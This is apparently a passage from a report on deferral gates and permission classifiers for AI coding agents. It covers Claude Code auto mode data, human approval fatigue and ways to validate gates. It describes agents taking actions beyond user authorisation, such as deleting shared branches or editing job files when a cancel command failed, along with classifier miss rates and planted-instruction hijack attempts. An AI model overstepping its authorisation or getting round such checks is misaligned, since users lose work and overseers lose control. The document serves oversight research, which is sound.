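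Some of the notes simulated an attack by telling the agent to ignore a safety limit. Given such a note, a gate that predicts takeovers might predict that the user would not object and allow the action. Safety Sentry can refuse the action. Because τ affects only the choice between executing and asking, an operator can lower it to reduce the number of questions without allowing any action that Safety Sentry would have refused.

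## What deployed coding agents show about human approval

A takeover predictor learns from what overseers do, so it protects users only if overseers tend to step in when an action would cause harm. Companies that run coding agents can check whether they do, using millions of user decisions. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest that people often correct an agent's direction but rarely refuse an individual command.

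### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Users of Claude Code can approve actions one at a time, or let the agent run and interrupt it when they see a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they have completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does before it next stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

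Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each action in advance and watch for trouble. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have supervised differently from the start.

When a coding agent asks for permission, the absence of a takeover means that the user clicked "approve", but when approval is automatic, it may only mean that the user was looking at something else. A predictor trained on both kinds of session therefore needs the approval mode as an input.

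People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to harm. Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. A gate trained on all these interruptions would sometimes pause an agent for being slow, which would add to the delay.

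Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stops on its own, it most often does so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops are to get approval for an action. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic employees intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more plausible that they intervened less because the agent had improved, rather than because they had stopped checking its work, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

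### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% the company reported in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if only 3% deserved refusal.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the intended work before it starts, when changing it is easy, whereas a permission prompt shows a single command in the middle of the work. Plans also give people more to disagree with, so the gap between the two rates doesn't only reflect how closely users pay attention. If a gate uses the earlier threshold of 6.7%, the base rate alone would justify asking about every plan. For individual commands, the agent should ask only when the predicted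 chance of refusal is more than twice the average.

Many users no longer see all the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still see, and a predictor trained on them can't learn what users would have refused in the other sessions.

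### One dangerous command among routine prompts

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it caused no harm. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the decisions of the classifier behind auto mode.

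| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

A gate that predicted every tester's answer correctly would defer at 143 of these commands and let the other 910 run. It would have perfect accuracy, precision and recall against the testers' decisions, but only 13.6% recall against needed takeovers. The classifier would score poorly as a predictor of the testers, because they agreed with only 137 of its 937 blocks. A benchmark built from approvals would therefore rank the perfect predictor, which lets through 86% of dangerous commands, above the classifier, which stops 89%.

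A more realistic predictor, unable to tell the testers apart, would give each planted command a 13.6% chance of refusal. That is above the 6.7% threshold, so the gate would request approval, and the testers would approve most of the commands. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because 5% is below the threshold, even a perfectly calibrated gate would stop requesting approval as its overseer got tired. Setting a higher loss for dangerous commands would make the gate request approval again, but testers would still approve about 95% of them.

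Turan argues that every routine prompt uses up attention that people may need later for a dangerous action, so a guard that prompts more often can be less safe. The experiment supports this, but it also shows that prompting less often can help only a little. Even if fewer prompts kept people as alert as they were at the start, people would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands.

These percentages may not apply to people working on their own code. The testers risked nothing by approving, and may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The company was also studying its own product to support a decision to make it the default. It doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands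 in these sessions, and a classifier that blocked almost everything would also have caught most of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic's data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

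### Why people approve

Not all approvals are deliberate. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they paid more attention to requests to write, to delete or to gain higher privileges, so a predictor could still learn something useful about what concerns them.

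Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% versus 43%). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long developers had used agents.

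People's reviewing habits can also change after a predictor is calibrated. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes, from AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. A predictor calibrated on the early reviews would have predicted twice as many requests for changes as the late reviews contained.

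The reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. But they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality, and if the code improved, the reviewers may have been right to approve more of it.

Even an attentive user can lack the information needed to refuse a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the action's effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

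### How auto mode decides

Auto mode does not predict the user's answer. It judges whether an action is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorised it. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Read-only actions, such as searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because users can review them through version control.
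3. All other actions go to the classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. The system removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue its case, and the output of its tools, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker.
4. In the first stage, the classifier gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
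5. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides.
6. If the second stage also blocks the action, the refusal goes back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system calls the human, or ends the process if the agent is running without a user interface.

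The command to delete the shared branches reaches the classifier at step 3. Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the command should fail this test even if the user approves every prompt.

Such a gate rarely interrupts people. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has a similar classifier that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent can often find another way to proceed after a block, and only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption.

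### From 17% misses to 81%

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the two stages.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about 9 of the 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

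In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the history of a shared branch. Better detection of dangerous commands would not correct this kind of mistake.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that make this judgement difficult. Its 128 prompts asked an agent to clean up branches or files, cancel jobs or restart services, but left the exact targets or the risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

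The paper's percentages imply that 142 of the 253 recorded actions were out of scope and that auto mode stopped 27 of them. Of the 115 it missed, 51 were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. For example, an agent that couldn't cancel a job with the usual command might instead edit the file that listed the jobs. Of the actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the ones the user had authorised.

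Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose unclear requests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later used the same prompts to examine whether any classifier could have known the right answer. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, they recorded 143 out-of-scope actions by three products, 132 of which broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files and the checker approved, but the benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own.

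The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, and had the products judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The figures for Claude Code come from only 24 out-of-scope actions. In three runs with the original requests, Claude Code missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, but the improvement is far larger than this variation. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But Yang and colleagues took the sentences stating the scope from the answer key, and a real user's instructions would be less complete.

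Some errors remained because the classifier lacked facts about the target. For example, a command may cancel a job by its number, while the owner's name appears only in the output of an earlier search. In a separate test that used several models and stated the scope, adding such outputs cut the miss rate for job cancellations from 60% to 4%. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive tool outputs, which protects it from planted instructions but can leave it without the information needed to identify the job's owner.

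A command can also do more than its text shows. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed this because the user had requested exactly that, but the tool also overwrote a source file. The paper proposes running the command in an isolated copy first and giving the approver a short report of its effects. In this case, the report showed that a comment had replaced the source code. A person asked to approve the command could use the same report.

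Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since March. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, changes to the classifier reduced its miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, all 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models in auto mode through planted instructions failed. This is little evidence of auto mode's effect, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about such attacks, responded that he wanted more independent confirmation.

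### Asking people about the flagged actions

A designer could combine the two approaches by having a classifier flag suspicious actions and a person decide whether to allow them. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier flagged 937 commands. If the testers had been asked about those commands and had answered as before, they would have stopped 137 of them. Fewer prompts, or a warning that a command looked dangerous, might have made the testers more careful.

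In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested the effect of asking users for approval less often. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action, a second decided only on actions that a model selected, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

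| | Every action | Model selects | User's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions stopped in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The model selected all seven unrequested actions, but people approved almost half of them. Asking people fewer questions did not make them stricter, though 18 actions may be too few to tire anyone. Writing their own rules did not help either, because they chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, which left the decision for later. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them because a participant had approved them.

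Not all of these approvals were mistakes. In the group that decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan labelled actions by whether the task required them, not by whether the participant wanted them. The actions also involved no real money or messages.

People may be better at saying when they want to be consulted than at answering routine prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. These stated preferences could provide training labels that don't depend on whether someone was paying attention when prompted.

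The wording of the question matters too. A prompt like "Allow this command?" makes it easy to click "approve" again. If the agent asks "Should I delete only your local branches, or also the ones on the shared server?", the user's answer supplies the missing rule, which both the agent and its classifier can use to determine what the user has authorised.

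## How a deferral gate can be validated

The ordinary logs of a deferral gate in use can't show how good it is. When an agent defers, nobody finds out whether the overseer would have stepped in unasked. If the agent asks before deleting shared branches and the user says no, she might have cancelled the command herself, or she might never have noticed it. When the agent acts without asking, a lack of takeovers is just as hard to interpret. A user who expects the agent to ask about anything risky watches less closely, so her silence can mean that the gate works or that she has stopped looking.

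### Outcomes that nobody sees

Statisticians call the first of these problems selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail decisions. A court learns whether defendants return for their hearing only if the judge releases them. Judges don't release defendants at random, so a model's error rate among those released can differ greatly from its error rate among all defendants.

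Their method, called contraction, uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. Researchers can remove the 10 defendants that the model rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, then compare how many of the remaining 80 fail to return to court with how many of the stricter judge's 80 do. The court knows all of these outcomes because every defendant in the comparison was released. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases. A company whose teams use different deferral thresholds could compare gates in the same way if it assigned tasks to teams at random.

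*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender that had repayment records only for the loans its officers had approved. The lender could use these records to test a model that was stricter than the officers, but not one that was more lenient. Likewise, the records of a gate that defers above 5% can be used to test a threshold of 3%, because the agent acted at the steps between 3% and 5%, but not a threshold of 10%. If the looser gate would let the agent act at 200 steps where the old one deferred, anywhere from 0 to 200 of them might have led to a takeover.

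### Predictions that change what people do

The second problem is that overseers adapt to the gate. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence the outcome they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using model θ, the model's performative risk is

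PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(Z; θ)],

the average loss on the cases that arise once the model is in use. An ordinary test measures the loss on cases collected beforehand.

The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function meets certain conditions and people's behaviour changes only a little when the model does. One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, a forecast of 50% leads to a 60% chance of heads. Retraining raises the forecast to 60%, which leads to a 62% chance. The next forecast, 62%, leads to 62.4%, and the series settles at 62.5%, where forecast and outcome agree.

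A forecast of 66.7% has a slightly lower average squared error than this stable forecast, even though heads then comes up only 63.3% of the time. It moves the chance of heads further from 50%, which makes the coin easier to predict.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that, for some kinds of model, two successive updates are enough to measure the feedback. In the coin example, the forecast rises by 10 points between the first two rounds and the outcome rises by 2, so the feedback strength is 0.2. The designer can then calculate the stable forecast without further retraining.

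A stable predictor can still be a bad basis for a gate. Suppose that 8% of one kind of step need a takeover, and that overseers catch three quarters of these before the gate is introduced. The predictor learns a takeover probability of 6%, which is below the 6.7% threshold, so the agent doesn't defer. The overseers come to rely on the gate and now catch only a quarter. After retraining, the predicted probability falls to 2% and stays there with further retraining. The forecasts match the recorded takeovers perfectly, but errors go uncorrected at 6% of these steps.

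Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, combine the two problems. They show that a lender that retrains only on accepted applicants can end up with a model as far as possible from the one it would have learned from complete records, even if applicants never change their behaviour. In their example, every applicant would repay, and the model favours a group that makes up a tenth of them. The model has a single setting, which raises one group's scores as it lowers the other's. With complete records, retraining would turn the setting to zero. But the lender accepts only the favoured tenth and sees all of them repay, so retraining turns the setting up to its maximum.

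Their remedy is to assume the worst about the missing outcomes, within whatever limits the designer can justify. For a simple linear model, the distance between one such update and the fully informed one is then at most

(R/γ) · E[(1 − O) · (u − l)],

where R and γ are constants, O is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 otherwise, and l and u are the lower and upper limits on the probability of the outcome. If a gate defers at 10% of steps and the designer knows nothing about them, the expected value is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Knowing that the probability lies between 30% and 50% at each of these steps would cut it to 0.02. In a simulated lending test, the method came close to retraining with every outcome known. Narrowing the limits requires someone to find out what happens at steps where the gate would normally defer.

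### An audit of 10,000 steps

An auditor can estimate the missing outcomes by sampling steps at random. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, of which the gate flags 1,000 for deferral. The auditor picks 50 flagged steps at random and lets the agent go ahead while an overseer watches. The overseer steps in at 20 of them, or 40%, so the gate was probably right on about 400 of the 1,000. The auditor also picks 300 of the 9,000 unflagged steps at random and sends them to reviewers, who object to 3, or 1%, so the gate probably missed about 90 takeovers. Estimated precision is 400/1,000, or 40%, and estimated recall is 400/490, or about 82%.

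The calculation has to weight the two samples differently, because each flagged step in the audit represents 20 steps and each unflagged one represents 30. Simply pooling the 23 takeovers and objections would give a recall of 20/23, or 87%. In general, the estimated number of due takeovers is

Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum covers the audited steps, yᵢ is 1 if step i led to a takeover or an objection and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance that the audit would pick that step. An auditor can sample more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are likely, as long as every step has some chance of selection and the auditor records that chance.

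These estimates are less precise than they look. With 20 takeovers in 50 steps, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 26% to 55%. With 3 objections in 300 steps, the number of misses could be anywhere from 19 to 260. The standard way to combine the two is to work with the logarithm of the ratio 400/90, whose variance is roughly

0.6/20 + 0.99/3 = 0.03 + 0.33.

The estimated recall is between 58% and 94%. More than 90% of the variance comes from the three objections, so the auditor should spend any extra time on unflagged steps. At the same rates, reviewing 3,000 unflagged steps would narrow the range to between 73% and 88%, while releasing 500 flagged steps instead of 50 would narrow it only to between 59% and 93%.

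The audit can still show whether the gate is worth having. If a pause takes 2 minutes and a missed takeover takes 30, the gate's 1,000 pauses and 90 missed takeovers take 1,000 × 2 + 90 × 30 = 4,700 minutes. Asking at every step would take 20,000 minutes, and never asking would take 14,700. Even with 260 misses, the gate would take only 9,800. These figures assume that the overseer gives the right answer whenever the agent asks.

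The audit also combines live takeovers with objections from reviewers who had time to think, and these are different kinds of evidence. Counting live takeovers at the unflagged steps instead would be worse. If overseers who relied on the gate stepped in at only 10 of the 9,000, recall would appear to be 400/410, or 98%. A better check is to send the 50 released steps to the reviewers as well and see how often they object where the overseer did not. The overseer and the reviewers should see flagged and unflagged steps mixed together, without the gate's scores, because people examine a step more critically when they know it has been flagged.

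Releasing flagged steps risks mistakes, and that risk is easiest to justify when a gate is new. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies the trade-off between the losses from accepting doubtful cases and the value of learning from them. In the simplest version of the problem, which ignores differences between cases, the best policy starts out lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. A designer could therefore release one flagged step in 20 at first and fewer later. The share shouldn't fall to zero, because the agent and its users keep changing.

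### Steps that can't go ahead

An auditor should release a flagged step only if someone can stop it in time or undo it, which rules out releasing steps that delete shared branches. If 20 of the 50 released steps were wrong deletions and each took a working day to repair, the repairs would take 20 working days.

For such steps, the auditor can use blind review. Reviewers see the user's request, the session history and the proposed command, but not the gate's score, the user's answer or later events. They say whether they would have stopped the command. Medicine has a similar problem when a treatment decision prevents doctors from seeing how the patient would otherwise have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) divides patients into those with a known outcome, for whom ordinary accuracy measures work, and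 those without one, for whom experts judge what would have happened. An auditor should likewise report results for reviewed deletions separately from those for released steps.

Reviewers may disagree, as Modgil's three annotators did about almost every step they marked, so at least two people should review each irreversible step, and the auditor should report how often they agreed. Some commands, such as a deletion, can also be replayed in an isolated copy of the repository to see whether they would destroy work that exists nowhere else. This shows whether a takeover was needed, but not whether this user would have taken over.

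### How many takeovers a test needs

A gate that catches all 300 takeovers in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1%, where the miss rate is the share of due takeovers at which the agent fails to ask. A gate with miss rate b catches 300 in a row with probability (1 − b)^300, which is 5% when b is 0.99%. If a test has no misses, dividing 3 by the number of takeovers gives approximately this 95% upper bound on the miss rate. The same 1% bound requires about 473 takeovers if the gate misses one, and about 628 if it misses two.

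When takeovers happen at one step in 1,000, collecting 300 of them takes about 300,000 steps. Reviewing those steps to identify the takeovers would take 833 hours at ten seconds per step. The smaller audit would not be enough, because 10,000 steps would contain only about 10 takeovers. If reviewers found no takeovers in 300 unflagged steps, the takeover rate among unflagged steps could still be 1%, ten times the base rate, so the gate might have missed every takeover.

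The same arithmetic applies to testing self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, concludes that these cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, demonstrating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, which is again 3 divided by the rate.

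The shortcut treats takeovers as independent, but takeovers by the same user are often similar. If 10 users each contribute m = 30 takeovers, and whether the gate catches them has a correlation of ρ = 0.1 within each user, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 3.9. The 300 takeovers then count as about 77 independent ones, and a test with no misses can only bound the miss rate at 3.9%. Thirty takeovers from each of 100 users would be far more informative.

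### What each kind of test can show

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out sessions | How well the predictor forecasts past takeovers | How people behave once the agent asks |
| Silent running | Calibration on current work | Whether asking helps |
| Planted cases | How often the gate catches rare, known dangers | How common they are, and dangers nobody thought of |
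| Simulated replay | What would have followed without a takeover | Whether the overseer would have stepped in |
| Randomised deployment | Whether one gate leads to lower losses than another | Which individual deferrals were right |

Testing on held-out sessions takes the fewest resources, but it is also the easiest test to get wrong. Advani and colleagues kept recordings of the same scene together when they divided their training data. They fixed every threshold and calibration before looking at the test data, and compared each monitor with a strong simple alternative. A monitor that read the internal data of a lane-mapping network reached an AUC of 0.780, but one that received only the finished lane map reached 0.825. Without that comparison, the first result would have looked like a good reason to use internal data. For a coding agent, the same approach means keeping each user's sessions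 together and checking whether the predictor beats a rule such as "ask before every deletion".

In silent running, the predictor estimates the probability of a takeover at each step, but neither the agent nor the overseer sees the estimate. Both act as they would without the predictor, so each prediction can be checked against whether the overseer took over, except at steps where the agent already asks her for other reasons. Hospitals test models this way. An NHS chest X-ray study, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hid the system's output from radiologists so that it couldn't affect patients' care.

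*The silent trial* describes a model meant to detect blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the researchers ran it silently on new patients. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, hospitals still have no formal guidance for silent trials and describe them inconsistently. A report on a silently run gate should therefore state what stayed hidden, from whom and for how long.

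Silent running still depends on an overseer who notices mistakes, and most testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment did not. Planted cases avoid this problem because the auditor knows the right answer in advance. They also help because dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work, and a team can plant 300 of them in a day. But a gate that catches all 300 may have learned to recognise the style of the test, and the test doesn't measure how often the gate defers needlessly in ordinary work.

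### Replaying what a takeover prevented

Waymo has used simulation to estimate what its cars would have done if their test drivers hadn't taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. The simulator receives the car's position, speed and sensor data from the moment before the takeover, and the driving software continues from there for a few seconds. If the simulated car overlaps another road user's recorded path, a collision might have occurred without the takeover.

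The recorded path can be misleading, however. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian, and the test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing, and the recorded car behind drives into it. Waymo replaces the recorded path in such cases with a model of how a person would brake or swerve. The published results use one fixed response for each situation, although real drivers' reaction times vary.

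The simulation showed no contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts over 6.1 million miles, which implies at least 29,000 takeovers. There were also 18 actual contacts, one of them during a further 65,000 driverless miles. Five of the eight most severe events were simulated, so a count of real collisions would have missed most of them. But a takeover without a simulated contact may still have been needed, for example to prevent a near miss or a traffic violation.

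Schwall and colleagues replayed each event with the software the car was running at the time. They had a newer version, but its developers had already learned from these takeovers, so its results could have been misleading. Similarly, if developers have trained a new gate for a coding agent on last month's incidents, the gate's performance on those incidents is weak evidence of how well it will work next month.

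Waymo also checks the simulator against reality, for instance by testing on a closed course whether a car brakes as hard as the simulated one. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor driving alone provides enough information to decide whether a car is ready. A coding agent's workspace is easier to copy than a road, but a copy leaves out colleagues who might have restored a deleted branch or built on a faulty change. Since an agent can act differently each time, the auditor should replay a step several times and report how often it caused harm.

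### Comparing gates at random

A company can also compare two gates by assigning sessions to them at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that random assignment can reveal the difference between two decision systems even though neither system's full error rate is known.

Suppose gate A defers 100 times per 1,000 steps and misses 10 needed takeovers, while gate B defers 130 times and misses 4. Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of needed takeovers. Gate B missed 6 fewer, so it must have made 6 more correct deferrals than A, however many of A's 100 were correct. The other 24 of B's 30 extra deferrals were needless. The extra pauses take 60 minutes and the avoided misses save 180, so B saves a net 120 minutes per 1,000 steps.

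The calculation requires a way to find misses that doesn't depend on the overseers, such as blind review or checking for later damage. Otherwise, a gate that makes overseers less watchful would seem to miss less, because they would catch fewer of its misses. The calculation also assumes that decisions at one step don't affect other steps. But an early correction changes later steps, so a company should randomise whole sessions instead of single steps and compare total losses per session.

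Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received an algorithm's bail recommendation in a random half of about 1,900 cases. The judge agreed with the algorithm 75.5% of the time with the recommendation and 69.9% without it, but the judge's error rate did not change. If overseers begin to agree with a gate more often, that is likewise not evidence that their decisions have improved.

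Randomised trials are expensive, and *AI as an intervention* recommends first using silent trials and past data to choose which model to test. A small pilot can also rule out a harmful design, and Vasudev and colleagues recommend a 50-task pilot before deployment. But 50 tasks can be too few. In their own pilot on household tasks, each run of 50 contained only five or six successes, so the estimate of how many successes the interventions spoiled rests on very few cases.

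### Calibration for each user, task and version

Because users step in at different rates, a predictor can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for each of them. But checking every combination of user and task separately takes too much data. To measure a takeover rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 250 steps. With 20 users, 5 kinds of task and 5 bands of predicted probability, that comes to 125,000 steps. A more practical approach is to estimate one correction for each user and one for each kind of task, and to check predictions near the threshold most carefully, because errors there change what the agent does.

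The correction also depends on which agent the predictor monitors. Vasudev and colleagues adjusted their failure predictor by dividing the log-odds of each prediction, log(p/(1 − p)), by a number called the temperature. The best temperature was 1.05 for MiniMax-M2.1, 2.27 for Qwen-3-8B and 8.81 for GLM-4.7. A raw prediction of 95% therefore becomes 94%, 79% and 58% respectively. Their system intervened above 60%, so it would intervene for the first two agents but not for GLM-4.7.

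A company that replaces the model behind its agent should therefore expect the old calibration to fail, even if the predictor stays the same. Users change too. In the earlier study of code reviewers, requests for changes halved over time. Routine audits can be slow to detect such drift. If the share of misses among unflagged steps rises from 1% to 2%, an auditor needs to review about 2,300 unflagged steps from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 300 reviews per 10,000 steps, the agent would take about 77,000 steps after the change before the auditor had reviewed enough of them.

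Changes in the share of steps that the gate flags, or in the mix of tasks and commands it receives, can give an earlier warning because measuring them requires no review. In the kidney trial, the changes in age and image format were visible in the input data. After an update, a company can also rerun its planted cases and replays within hours, and run the new version silently beside the old one before letting it decide when to ask.

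### How a question changes the answer

Designers often estimate how well a gate will work by combining its decisions with answers people gave earlier, without AI. This assumes that people answer equally well when an AI hands them the case. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from wildlife cameras. An AI decided whether each picture contained an animal and deferred when it was unsure.

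Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 pictures, all of which the AI had deferred. Depending on the picture, participants were told that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, both, or neither. They were right 58.4% of the time when told neither and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder in the second case because they expected a difficult picture. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. When participants saw only a prediction and it was wrong, they were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% in the other conditions.

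Individual volunteers had earlier labelled about 96% of pictures from the same collection correctly. The participants did much worse mainly because the deferred pictures were hard, and the researchers had chosen them so that the AI was wrong on about half of them. A designer who used 96% as the human's accuracy in a deferral rule would greatly overestimate the benefit of asking the human.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found a less favourable effect among 259 clinicians. Each clinician treated nine simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each needing a different treatment. They treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, they were randomly split into two groups. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other, the system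 withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

| Decisions on the withheld predictions | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

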